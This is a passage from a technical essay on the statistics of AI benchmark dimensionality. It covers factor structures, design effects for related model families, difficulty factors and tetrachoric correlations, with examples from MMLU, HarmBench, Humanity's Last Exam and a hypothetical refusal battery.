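Much of the separation comes from copyright. The direct and contextual factors correlate at 0.785, while the copyright factor correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. When they removed the copyright items and repeated the comparison, the one-dimensional model scored 0.293 and the two-dimensional model scored 0.278. The difference of 0.015 appeared in all five splits, but it is about a quarter of the earlier difference of 0.064.

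That smaller difference is more relevant to the agent probes, which also place a harmful request inside a longer context. A correlation of 0.785 means that models with the same level of refusal on direct requests still vary on contextual ones, with a standard deviation of 0.62. This is a sizeable difference, but the five splits all hide single responses from the same 81 models, so they don't test whether it would persist with new models or new prompts. On a few items, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall score also differed, but most of these differences disappeared when the auditors scored the three kinds of request separately.

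### STEM and non-STEM questions in MMLU

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) found that MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, has a second dimension that is easy to detect but very small. The paper estimated two abilities for each of 1,000 open-weight models, one for science and mathematics (STEM) questions and one for the rest. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. A separate calculation, which divided the correlation between subscores by their reliabilities, gave 0.977 (95% interval 0.974 to 0.980).

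The larger structure still predicted better, improving the total log-likelihood of 703,696 hidden responses by 243.6, or 8.2 standard errors from zero. But the gain is only about 0.0003 per response, compared with 0.015 for HarmBench without copyright items. The significance is also somewhat inflated because only 869 of the 1,000 models are distinct, and a hidden response from a duplicated model probably has a visible copy.

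For most models, a single MMLU score loses little information. The two standardised abilities were within 0.25 of each other in 83.5% of models. Some reasoning-tuned models were exceptions, such as Qwen2-72B, whose STEM ability was 0.88 higher than its other ability. A high correlation across the sample can therefore hide a large difference in a particular model.

It is also unclear whether separating STEM from other subjects changes the rankings more than a random division would. Of the top 50 models on the full test, 22% fell out of the top 50 on STEM questions alone. When Paquin and Jain repeated the calculation with random groups of whole subjects, matched for size, the figure was 22.4%. Scores on any set of related subjects may differ slightly from the overall score, so evaluators should compare their chosen division with random ones.

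### Fitting structures to shuffled benchmark labels

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on a larger scale in *AI Cartography*, using results from more than 4,000 Open LLM Leaderboard entries on six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, IFEval (following instructions), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories), GPQA and difficult mathematics problems. Fitting all the items together was impractical, so they drew a small set of items from each benchmark, fitted six structures to them, and repeated this 400 times.

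They also shuffled the benchmark labels, so that a factor meant for mathematics items, for example, covered a random mixture of items. If a structure fits well because it describes the benchmarks, shuffling should worsen the fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a structure reproduces the correlations between items than a structure that treats all items as unrelated. Its maximum is 1. AUC is the chance that a structure gives a randomly chosen pass a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen fail.

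| Structure | CFI, real labels | CFI, shuffled labels | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors | 0.344 | 0.113 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.760 | no labels to shuffle | 0.90 |
| Six factors under one general factor | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.804 | 0.779 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.843 | 0.797 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated narrower factors | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.77 |

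The bifactor structure improved on one general factor by 0.083 with the real labels and by 0.037 with random ones, so nearly half of its advantage was unrelated to the benchmarks. For the version with correlated narrower factors, the share was 87%. Extra factors can fit the correlations that remain among almost any group of items.

Likelihood-ratio tests did not help in choosing a model, because with thousands of rows even a trivial improvement in fit is statistically significant. The bifactor model fit significantly better than a single general factor in every replication, and the version with correlated narrower factors fit significantly better still.

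The structures rank differently on held-out predictions. Six unrelated factors reproduced the correlations worst but predicted individual responses as well as any structure, since a separate score for each benchmark predicts other items in that benchmark well. Six correlated factors had an AUC of only 0.73, which is harder to interpret because placing the same factors under one general factor gave almost the same CFI but an AUC of 0.94. The difference may reflect trouble estimating the factor scores rather than a fault in the structure.

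Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure for its balance of fit, prediction and simplicity, but it still left residual correlations between items. They calculated modification indices for every structure and found dependence that persisted across the samples of items. All six structures underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related overall, but they overestimated the links between MuSR and IFEval items. Hardy and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions raises IFEval scores and lowers MuSR scores. Similar behavior among related entries could also leave residual correlations, and the contributor who submitted an entry accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores.

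They also warn that bifactor models fitted to human data tend to exaggerate the general factor and absorb local dependence, and that nobody has studied whether this also happens with language model data. A good bifactor fit is therefore weak evidence that the narrower factors are real abilities.

The shuffling test is easy to adapt to the refusal battery. The evaluators measure how much the fit improves when the 12 agent probes get their own factor, then do the same for many random sets of 12 drawn only from the 40 original probes. Sets drawn from the whole battery would contain almost three agent probes on average, so they would pick up part of any real second dimension.

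### Refactor analysis

Most of these fit measures assess how well a structure reproduces correlations. Hardy proposes checking whether one dimension can reproduce the response matrix itself. Refactor analysis derives a number for each probe from the correlations between columns, and a number for each model from those between rows. Multiplying each model's number by each probe's number gives a predicted matrix. The analyst then finds the rising curve that best converts these products into passes and fails, and calculates the share of variance explained. A version called Verifactor applies the same test to hidden blocks of the matrix.

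In simulations with one real dimension, the new measures agreed with older indices such as the ECV. But across 200 public data sets, the older indices were only weakly related to how well one dimension recovered the responses, especially in hidden blocks. Hardy also found that recovery fell less from the full matrix to the hidden blocks in 19 AI benchmarks than in these data sets.

Poor recovery alone is not evidence of a second dimension, because passes and fails are very noisy. Suppose a battery measures one trait, its probes all have equal difficulty and discrimination, half the models pass each probe, and any two probes correlate at 0.2. Even predictions based on each model's true chance of passing would explain only 20% of the variance in the results.

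Good recovery can also mislead, depending on the measure of correlation. Hardy recommends the quadrant correlation, which for pass/fail results is the share of models that get the same result on two probes minus the share that get different results. If 90% of models pass each of two unrelated probes, 82% would get the same result on both, giving a quadrant correlation of 0.64. Evaluators who use Refactor analysis on an extended battery should therefore also run it on data simulated from one dimension with the same pass rates, and compare the recovery.

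## Few models, many of them related

AI evaluators often have fewer models than probes, and many of the models are closely related. Either problem can make a battery that measures one trait seem to have more than one dimension. A small sample of models can also hide a real dimension.

### When probes outnumber models

A correlation matrix computed from n models has a rank of at most n − 1, because the n numbers in each standardised column add up to zero. With 29 models and 428 probes, at least 400 of the 428 eigenvalues are zero, whatever the probes measure. The usual misfit statistic for a factor model contains the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, which is the product of its eigenvalues. If any eigenvalue is zero, that logarithm is minus infinity, and neither the chi-squared statistic nor the indices computed from it, such as the CFI, can be calculated.

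The invented refusal battery, with 60 models and 52 probes, is just inside the limit, and eight more probes would put it over. Inverting its matrix is already unreliable. If the 52 probes were completely unrelated, every true eigenvalue would be 1, but the smallest eigenvalue estimated from 60 models would be around 0.005. Any method that inverts the matrix divides by that number, which magnifies noise about 200 times.

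For pass/fail data, analysts often use tetrachoric correlations, which estimate the correlations between the continuous scores assumed to underlie the results. Software estimates each pair separately, so the estimates can be inconsistent with one another. If one probe correlates at 0.9 with each of two others, those two must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. With only a few dozen models, the three separate estimates can easily be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the matrix then implies that some weighted sum of the scores has a negative variance.

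Discrimination estimates can also grow without limit. Suppose 5 of 29 models pass a probe, and they happen to be the five with the highest trait levels. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain, a steeper curve always fits such results better, so no finite discrimination is best. Luck alone can produce this pattern among a few dozen models, whereas someone nearly always breaks it among thousands of test-takers.

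To estimate how much of a high discrimination is luck, they split their models into two random halves, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 probes with the highest discriminations in one half. In the other half, those probes kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards plausible values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Priors keep the estimates finite, but they add no evidence about the number of dimensions.

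Adding models reduces the error in probe parameters only slowly. In simulations, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that this error falls with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many. Recording a model's probability of answering correctly, instead of a pass or fail, reduced the error at any given number of models but did not change this rate.

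### 29 models on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote to be too hard for the models of the time. The questions fall into eight subjects, and people often treat the subject scores as measures of separate abilities. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested this assumption in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*. They gave 37 models the 513 text-only multiple-choice questions, then dropped eight models with too many missing answers and 85 questions that all the remaining models got wrong, leaving 29 models and 428 questions.

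The tetrachoric matrix lacked full rank and implied negative variances, which ruled out confirmatory factor analysis. Depending on the random starting point, between 14% and 26% of the discriminations exceeded 5, and the researchers capped them at 5. A capped question still provides as much information at its peak as eleven questions with the median discrimination of 1.49.

They used four statistics that do not require inverting a matrix:

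- Domain R² treats each question as a point with 29 coordinates, one per model, and reduces the points to three principal components. The statistic is the share of variance in those components that the subject labels explain.
- The residual difference removes a general factor from the correlations between questions, then compares pairs from the same subject with pairs from different subjects. Cohen's d expresses the gap in standard deviations.
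- The lowest ability correlation uses the four subjects with at least 50 questions. It estimates each model's ability in each of these subjects, correlates the estimates with overall ability, and takes the smallest of the four correlations.
- The median subject correlation is the middle value of the rank correlations between models' accuracies, over all 28 pairs of subjects.

None of these statistics has an obvious expected value if the models differ on only one trait, so the researchers simulated a null distribution for each. They generated artificial results for 29 models on 428 questions, using the estimated difficulties and the capped discriminations. They repeated this 500 times for the two quicker statistics and 300 times for the others.

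| Statistic | Observed | Average with one trait | Position in the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain R² | 0.035 | 0.031 | 75th percentile |
| Residual difference (d) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 65th percentile |
| Lowest ability correlation | 0.81 | 0.82 | 36th percentile |
| Median subject correlation | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.6th percentile |

The residual correlations need to be compared with the null because they are misleading on their own. They averaged −0.462 within subjects and −0.466 between subjects. They are this negative because the researchers subtracted predictions that apply to hidden scores from correlations between raw passes and fails, which are weaker. The simulated data went through the same subtraction, so the comparison is still fair. Similarly, a single trait produces an ability correlation of 0.81 with this few models, so that value is not evidence of a partly separate skill.

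Three of the four statistics therefore showed no subject structure, but the fourth was well outside its null distribution. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subjects do not behave as separate abilities, although models' rankings shift somewhat between subjects.

To find out what each statistic could have detected, they also simulated data with two or three traits, each covering a group of subjects. The table gives the share of simulated datasets in which each statistic was significant, with the two-trait figure first.

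| Statistic | True correlation 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain R² | 37% / 33% | 79% / 79% | 97% / 97% |
| Residual difference (d) | 26% / 37% | 55% / 72% | 72% / 87% |
| Lowest ability correlation | 9% / 12% | 21% / 17% | 37% / 57% |
| Median subject correlation | 13% / 14% | 26% / 31% | 50% / 56% |

The kind of structure that the researchers simulated can't easily explain the mixed result. A median subject correlation of 0.43 is typical of traits that correlate at 0.5 or 0.6, but domain R² detected traits this distinct in nearly every simulation.

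The simulations did not cover the possibility that the eight subjects each measure a slightly different trait, instead of sharing two or three. In the simulated two-trait structure, 13 of the 28 pairs of subjects share a trait, so their correlations stay high. With eight traits, all 28 correlations would fall, while domain R² might miss most of the structure because it uses only three components.

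The null may also be slightly wrong. The simulated models' trait levels came from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real estimates. But most of the real models are bunched together, with the middle 80% between −1.14 and −0.26 and a few far outside that range. A normal distribution with the same spread would probably place the middle models further apart, which would make their simulated rankings too consistent across subjects and the expected value of 0.68 too high.

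The significance level is also uncertain. A percentile of 0.6 means three of the 500 simulated datasets had a median correlation as low as the real one, so the true probability could be from about 0.1% to 1.7%. Correcting for four tests multiplies that probability by four. I would treat the result as a reason to collect more models, not as establishing a second dimension.

### What a non-significant result is worth

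A non-significant result is strong evidence against a second dimension only if the test had high power, meaning a high chance of detecting one. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we think one trait and two traits correlating at 0.8 are equally likely. With one trait, a test at the 5% level is non-significant 95% of the time. With two, domain R² is non-significant 21% of the time, so a non-significant result lowers the chance of two traits from 50% to 21/(21 + 95), or 18%. The lowest ability correlation is non-significant 79% of the time with two traits, so the same result lowers the chance only to 45%.

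When two traits correlate at 0.9, even domain R² lowers the chance only to 40%. A study of this size would usually detect a difference as large as the one between direct and contextual refusals in HarmBench, which correlated at 0.785, but would almost certainly miss one as small as the difference between STEM and other questions in MMLU, which correlated at 0.965.

Evaluators can estimate power before running any models by choosing the smallest second dimension that would change a decision, simulating batteries that contain it, and counting how often their test finds it. The estimate applies only to the structure they simulated. Sharma and colleagues point out that all four of their own statistics depend on subject labels and would miss a trait that cuts across subjects.

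### When one family looks like a dimension

The simulated nulls also treat the models as independent draws, which they rarely are. Many leaderboard entries are derived from a few base models, as fine-tunes (copies with further training), merges (combinations of several models' weights) or quantizations (copies stored at lower numerical precision). Hardy and colleagues call this "pseudo-replication".

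Suppose 20 of the 60 models in the refusal battery derive from one base model that tends to continue a task after encountering a harmful email. At the same trait level, those 20 models each have a 30% chance of passing each agent probe, while the other 40 each have a 60% chance. This difference gives any two agent probes a covariance of 1/3 × 2/3 × 0.3² = 0.02. The overall pass rate is 50%, so each probe has a variance of 0.25, and the correlation is 0.08.

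If the models were independent, the average over the 66 pairs of agent probes would have a standard error of 0.016. An average of 0.08 is five standard errors from zero, so the evaluators would report a second dimension. The 20 models do behave differently, which matters to anyone deploying one of them. But the apparent dimension comes from one developer's training run, so it is little evidence that models in general differ in this way.

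Related models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 349 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against about 13% if they had chosen at random. The rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

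Hardy and colleagues also found that the contributor of a leaderboard entry accounted for 8.6% of the variance in benchmark scores, or 7.8% after allowing for model size, while base architecture accounted for 4.2%. Differences in average score between benchmarks accounted for another 43%, and excluding them raises the contributor's share to 15%. "Contributor" means a Hugging Face account combined with whether the entry and its base model were still available, so the figure doesn't measure the causal effect of a person or company. The contributor's share remained larger than the architecture's when the researchers used finer or coarser categories.

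Most of this variance would strengthen the general factor rather than look like a second dimension, because the 8.6% is a contributor's average effect across all six benchmarks. The interaction between contributor and benchmark, which accounted for 3.7% of the variance, is more likely to look like a second dimension, because it means that some contributors' models do unusually well on particular benchmarks.

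### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure the cost of related observations with the design effect. Let a family have m models whose scores have variance σ² and correlate with one another at ρ. The sum of their scores has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the variance of the family's mean is

σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If the models were independent, the variance of their average score would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) divides the sample size by it to get an effective sample size. If the 60 models come in 12 families of five with ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 60 models then provide about as much information about an average score as 18 independent models (60/3.4).

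Adding more models from the same families barely increases the effective sample size. With ten models in each of the 12 families, the 120 models would be equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and adding more to each family could never raise that number above 12/0.6, or 20. Adding 12 new families of five instead would also bring the total to 120 models, but the effective sample size would be 35.

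The formula is meant for averages, so it is only a guide for dimensionality tests, which use correlations. A correlation is an average of products. If two probes are unrelated and siblings' residuals correlate at 0.6 on each, the siblings' products correlate at only 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The design effect is then 2.44, and the 60 models provide about as much information as 25 independent ones. But if siblings fully share a habit that affects all the agent probes, there are only 12 independent observations of that habit, even if the siblings' overall trait levels correlate at 0.6.

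The right value of ρ is also hard to find. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured how closely siblings' scores move together when the questions change. Average correlations in 12 leaderboard families ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71, compared with 0.50 between models from different providers. These values measure similarity across questions, whereas ρ measures similarity across families on a given score, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula. They also depend on how the questions are resampled. For one set of fine-tunes, the median was 0.46 when Yang and Chen resampled single questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole MMLU subjects.

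### Finding the families

Every remedy requires knowing which models are related, and published names are an unreliable guide. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, yet they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on questions about cultural values. Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT made identical choices on all 214 questions with usable answers, and the researchers counted them as one model.

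Evaluators can look for such pairs by comparing rows of the response matrix. PhyloLM, a method from 2024, infers family trees of models from free text. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as a variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. It doesn't need a model's weights, so it also works on closed models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applied PhyloLM to 30 models, using 128 prompts and 32 responses per prompt.

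### Remedies for related models

The easiest check is to repeat the analysis without each family of models in turn and see whether the second dimension remains. In the example of the 20 related models, removing them would lower the average residual correlation from 0.08 to about zero, which would identify them as the source. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), a study of methods for predicting annotators' judgments, used this check by refitting its regression six times, each time without one family of algorithms. The check is less useful when several families share a tendency, for instance because their developers used the same training data.

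A more demanding version is to predict the held-out family's results. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) did this for benchmark scores, holding out whole families from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The Qwen family had 58 or 59 models and the other four had about 20 each. If a second dimension fitted without the Qwen models also improves predictions for them, it is not specific to Qwen models.

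Resampling whole families gives a more realistic margin of error. The evaluators draw 12 families at random with replacement, include every model in each family drawn, recompute the average residual correlation, and repeat this thousands of times. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) similarly resampled whole pairings of models and got intervals about 1.5 times as wide as when it treated every conversation as independent, a design effect of about 2.25.

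This method suits a simple average better than a full factor analysis. Drawing 12 families at random with replacement yields only about eight distinct families, or about 40 models, so the correlation matrix of the 52 probes loses rank. Twelve families are also few for any method of this kind. Didenko and colleagues cite a minimum of about 50 clusters, and say that with 11 to 20 clusters a nominal 5% test gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time.

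Family-level random effects build the relationships into the statistical model. Each model's level on each latent dimension becomes the sum of a family effect and its own deviation:

θ_ik = μ_k + u_f(i),k + e_ik

Here k is the dimension, f(i) is the family of model i, u is the family effect and e is the deviation. Hardy and colleagues used a version of this that replaced families with contributors and added terms for model size and type of training. For an extended battery, the most useful output is the split of the second dimension's variance between u and e. If nearly all of it is in u, the evidence amounts to 12 observations, but the evidence is stronger if models in the same family also differ from one another.

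Random effects on the traits do not capture a family's quirks on single probes, so some false residual correlation can remain. Evaluators should not subtract the family effects when they report how safe each model is, because a family's tendency to refuse is part of every member's behaviour, whatever its origin.

Keeping one model per family avoids most of these difficulties but discards data. The loss is small when models in a family are nearly identical, because at ρ = 0.9 the 60 models carry only as much information as 13 independent ones. At ρ = 0.2 they carry as much as 33, so cutting them to 12 loses most of the information.

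Even 12 models are enough for a test that averages the residual correlations over all 66 pairs of agent probes. If the residuals are unrelated, that average has a standard error of 0.037. The average of 0.25 in the continuous example would be nearly seven standard errors from zero, and the 0.10 for pass/fail probes with 90% pass rates would be 2.7 standard errors from zero. The evaluators would still need all 60 models to estimate the probes' difficulties and discriminations. They can also repeat the random choice of one model per family many times and average the results, which removes the variation due to which models were chosen but not the uncertainty from having only 12 families.

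## Easy and hard probes mistaken for different traits

A battery that measures one trait can seem to measure two because some of its probes are easy and others are hard, even when it is run on many unrelated models. Psychometricians call the spurious dimension a difficulty factor. Extended batteries are especially prone to it because the added probes are often the hard ones.

### A limit on correlations between passes and fails

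Suppose two probes order models perfectly on a single trait. The easy one has a pass rate of 90%, the hard one 20%, and every model that passes the hard one also passes the easy one. So 20% of models pass both, compared with 18% (0.9 × 0.2) if the probes were unrelated, and the covariance is 0.02. The standard deviations are √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 and √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, which gives a correlation of 0.02/(0.3 × 0.4), or 0.17. This is the highest correlation possible for probes with these pass rates. Two probes with equal pass rates can reach 1, because exactly the same models can pass both.

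In a battery of two of these easy probes and two of these hard ones, the correlations are 1 within each pair and 0.17 between pairs. One factor cannot reproduce these correlations, because a correlation of 1 within each pair requires loadings of 1, which would make the correlations between pairs 1 as well. The second principal component accounts for 42% of the variance, even though the models differ on only one trait.

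### From difficulty to curvature

McDonald (1967) recounts the early history in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*. In 1941 J. P. Guilford analysed a test of pitch discrimination and found a factor that followed the difficulty of the items. This could have meant that people use one ability to tell distant notes apart and another for close ones. In the same year George Ferguson pointed out that ordinary correlations between pass/fail scores, known as phi coefficients, would produce extra factors whenever items differed widely in difficulty. Wherry and Gaylord replied in 1944 that the choice of correlation was at fault, and recommended tetrachoric correlations instead.

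McDonald, developing a suggestion by W. A. Gibson, traced the problem to the factor model itself. In a linear factor model, the chance of a pass rises in a straight line with the trait, θ. But a probability must stay between 0 and 1, so the actual curve bends. An easy probe's curve rises among weak models and flattens among strong ones, and a hard probe's curve does the reverse. Adding a θ² term to the straight line captures much of the bend, with a negative coefficient for easy probes and a positive one for hard probes. If the trait has a symmetric distribution, θ² is uncorrelated with θ, so it appears as a second factor in a linear analysis.

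The invented refusal battery shows how large this factor can be. Let the hidden scores behind all 52 probes load 0.6 on a single trait, and let the pass rates be 90% on the 40 original probes and 20% on the 12 added ones. The hidden scores all correlate at 0.36, but the passes and fails do not:

| Pair of probes | Straight-line part | θ² part | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two original | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
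| Two added | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| One original, one added | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.12 |

If the evaluators estimate the trait from the original probes and remove it with a linear factor model, the added probes still have a residual correlation of 0.13. A real second trait produced similar correlations, from 0.10 to 0.16, in the earlier pass/fail example. With 60 independent models, the average correlation over the 66 pairs would be about eight standard errors from zero.

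McDonald found the same pattern in Raven's matrices. The loadings on one factor followed the subtests' average scores, and that factor matched the θ² term of a single-trait model. In a 1974 simulation study by McDonald and Ahlawat, as summarised in Hattie's *Methodology Review*, items with straight-line relations to the trait produced no spurious factors, while items with S-shaped curves could produce a series of them. Items with quadratic curves could also produce spurious factors that had no link to difficulty. McDonald and Ahlawat therefore proposed replacing the term "factors due to difficulty" with "factors due to nonlinearity".

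A factor whose loadings follow difficulty can still reflect a real trait. McDonald gives Guilford's pitch test as a possible example, since easy and hard tasks may differ in kind as well as in difficulty. Agent probes may be another example. Resisting a harmful instruction buried in an inbox could be harder than refusing a direct request because it requires an additional trait.

### Floors and ceilings

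Evaluators usually have a good reason to make added probes harder. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 vision-language models on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, and average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted an item response model to 11 text benchmarks. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. The exact figures are uncertain with only 12 models. Still, a model two units above a probe with a discrimination of 1.4 would pass it 94% of the time. Probes hard enough to separate such models will have much lower pass rates than the old ones, so the difficulty factor will exactly separate the added probes from the original ones.

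An easy half and a hard half of a battery can also look like separate traits because they distinguish different models. Suppose the easy probes have a difficulty of −2, the hard probes have a difficulty of 2, and all have a discrimination of 2. The table shows the chance of a pass at four trait levels:

| Trait level | Easy probe | Hard probe |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50% | 0.03% |
| −1 | 88% | 0.2% |
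| 1 | 99.8% | 12% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 50% |

The easy half separates the first two models and the hard half separates the last two. If trait levels follow a standard normal distribution, the two halves' pass rates correlate at only 0.27, however many probes each half contains. Rank correlations don't reliably fix this, because with a finite number of probes the order of models near a floor or ceiling is mostly noise.

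Some probes that no model passes are also broken. Yuan and colleagues identified 695 items that none of their 12 models answered correctly, and reviewers found that 27.8% of these had a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or an unreliable scorer. If a few models later pass such items for the wrong reason, the results can show a misleading pattern among the battery's hardest items.

### Guessing

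On a multiple-choice probe, even a very weak model sometimes passes. The three-parameter model therefore adds the guessing parameter, c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Guessing weakens correlations most among hard probes, because a larger share of their passes are lucky guesses. Suppose 90% of models can solve both of two easy questions, 20% can solve both of two hard ones, and the rest guess independently among four options on each question. Without guessing, the two questions in each pair would correlate at 1. With guessing, the correlation is 0.73 for the easy pair and 0.38 for the hard pair.

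If the evaluators leave out the guessing parameter c, the software flattens the curves of hard probes to fit the weak models' lucky passes. The flattened curves predict too few passes among the weakest and strongest models and too many in between. Because all the hard probes share this error, their residuals correlate and can look like a second trait. Refusal probes can have a similar problem when weak models pass because they cannot comply, as may happen on HarmBench.

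### Tetrachoric correlations

Software calculates a tetrachoric correlation by first using each probe's pass rate to place a threshold on a normal curve. It then finds the correlation between the hidden scores that best reproduces how many models passed both probes, only one or neither. For the probes with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.2 at the start of this section, the tetrachoric correlation is 1 instead of 0.17.

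Tucker, Humphreys and Roznowski wrote in *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items* (1986) that "everyone knows" phi coefficients produce difficulty factors. But they also warned that the sampling error of tetrachorics varies widely with difficulty, and that an easy item and a hard one can have a tetrachoric correlation of 1 by chance, when no one both fails the easy item and passes the hard one. With 60 models, suppose 6 fail the easy probe and 12 pass the hard one. If the probes are unrelated, the chance that these two groups don't overlap is about 25%. The invented battery has 480 pairs of one original and one added probe, so more than 100 of them could show a perfect correlation even if the two sets had nothing in common.

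Guessing biases tetrachorics too. For the two hard questions above, the tetrachoric correlation is about 0.56, although the underlying knowledge correlates at 1. Hattie cites Frederic Lord's firm advice against using tetrachorics when people can guess. Tetrachorics also assume that the hidden scores are normally distributed, which is doubtful for a pool of a few strong families and many weak fine-tunes.

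A matrix of tetrachoric correlations can also be inconsistent, as it was for Humanity's Last Exam. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* replaces such a matrix with the nearest valid one before calculating eigenvalues. It measures the misfit of a single factor on the original matrix, because the replacement could hide some of the misfit.

### Other remedies

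Item response models avoid the problem more directly by fitting the curve. If the curve has the right shape and the trait levels are accurate, the residual correlation of 0.13 in the invented battery disappears. Hattie reviewed dozens of indices and suggested that the most useful might be those based on the residuals from a two-parameter or three-parameter model. But these models need enough data to estimate each probe's curve, and guessing parameters are especially hard to estimate from a few dozen AI models.

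Matching probes on difficulty requires fewer assumptions. If the original scale includes some probes with pass rates near 20%, evaluators can check whether the added probes correlate more strongly with one another than with those original probes. With a single trait and equal loadings, both sets of correlations average 0.20. If the added probes share a second trait that the original probes don't measure, their correlations with one another are higher. However, a saturated scale may have no such hard probes, and pass rates from 60 models have standard errors of about five percentage points. Writing some easy agent probes would also help, and would show whether the new format matters when the task isn't hard.

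A narrow range of difficulty also helps some statistical tests. In Tucker and colleagues' simulations with 125 or 500 test-takers, the most accurate index, which was based on local independence, did substantially better when item difficulties were close together than when they were spread out.

Evaluators can also replace each pass or fail with the share of passes over many attempts. This removes noise but not curvature, which is why the correlation between easy and hard halves is only 0.27 even with an unlimited number of probes. Converting each chance P to its log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), removes the curvature under the two-parameter model, because the log-odds equal a(θ − b), which is linear in θ. But floors and ceilings remain a problem, because the estimated log-odds are infinite for a model that passes all 20 attempts and negative infinite for one that fails them all.

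Simulated nulls can account for difficulty factors if they keep both the pass rates and the trait. Data simulated from a fitted one-dimensional item response model keep both, so they contain the same kind of curvature as the real data. Shuffling the columns removes the trait and the shared curvature it produces, so parallel analysis based on shuffled data can count a difficulty factor as real. Simulated data can lead to a similar error if the fitted model omits guessing that affected the real results.

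### BenchScope and the participation ratio

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured the breadth of 22 benchmarks with the participation ratio, which they call effective dimensionality:

ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here the λ are the variances of the principal components. ED is 1 if one component has all the variance, and K if K components share it equally. In simulated pass/fail data for 100 models and 500 tasks, with between 1 and 20 real dimensions, ED overstated the number of dimensions by a factor of 1.5 to 8, and was furthest off when there were few. Using tetrachoric correlations lowered ED by 41% to 51%.

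Noise in individual probes also raises ED, even when all the probes are equally hard. If p probes measure one trait equally well and every pair correlates at r, ED is p/(1 + (p − 1)r²), so 52 probes with correlations of 0.2 have an ED of 17 despite measuring only one trait. Converting scores to passes and fails adds this kind of noise. The six benchmark scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard had an ED of 1.66, which rose to 2.96 when Sha and Zhao converted each score to a pass or fail at a threshold of 0.4.

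ED also depends heavily on which models evaluators test. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, had an ED of 29 with 153 models and 7 with 10 models, where the highest possible ED is 9. MMLU-Pro had an ED of 6.8 with 47 models and 20.8 in a separate matrix with 118. Evaluators who compare ED before and after adding probes should use the same models both times.

A low ED does not rule out a second trait, because a dominant general factor keeps ED low no matter how many small dimensions accompany it. On a benchmark of function calls, Sha and Zhao measured an ED of 1.5 but found three dimensions with parallel analysis, which contradicts their description of ED as an upper bound on the number of dimensions.

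For BigCodeBench, they also compared the components with shuffled columns, and eight exceeded the 95% threshold. Only the first two were even moderately stable across random halves of the models. Shuffled columns contain no difficulty factors, so some of the eight could be curvature. Stability can't rule this out, because a difficulty factor should also reappear in both halves. However, the second component separated models built for coding from general-purpose ones, which suggests it reflects more than difficulty.

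Rising pass rates can also change ED. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, ED fell as newer agents solved more tasks. ED showed no trend on 70 tasks whose variance had changed by less than 20%. This suggests the fall came at least partly from tasks reaching their ceiling, although a trend is harder to detect in 70 tasks than in all 500.

### Probabilities and passes on MMLU

*Joint Estimation*, which appeared in November 2026, compared binary results with the probabilities that models assign to correct answers. It simulated 100 models with a single ability and 100 questions of varying difficulty. The first principal component explained 49% of the variance in the binary results, even with tetrachoric correlations, and 100% of the variance in the probabilities. The 100% figure depends on two favourable choices. The simulated probabilities had no noise, and the analysis converted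 them to ranks and then to normal scores, which removed the curvature in the relationships between questions. Ordinary correlations between the raw probabilities would have been below 1.

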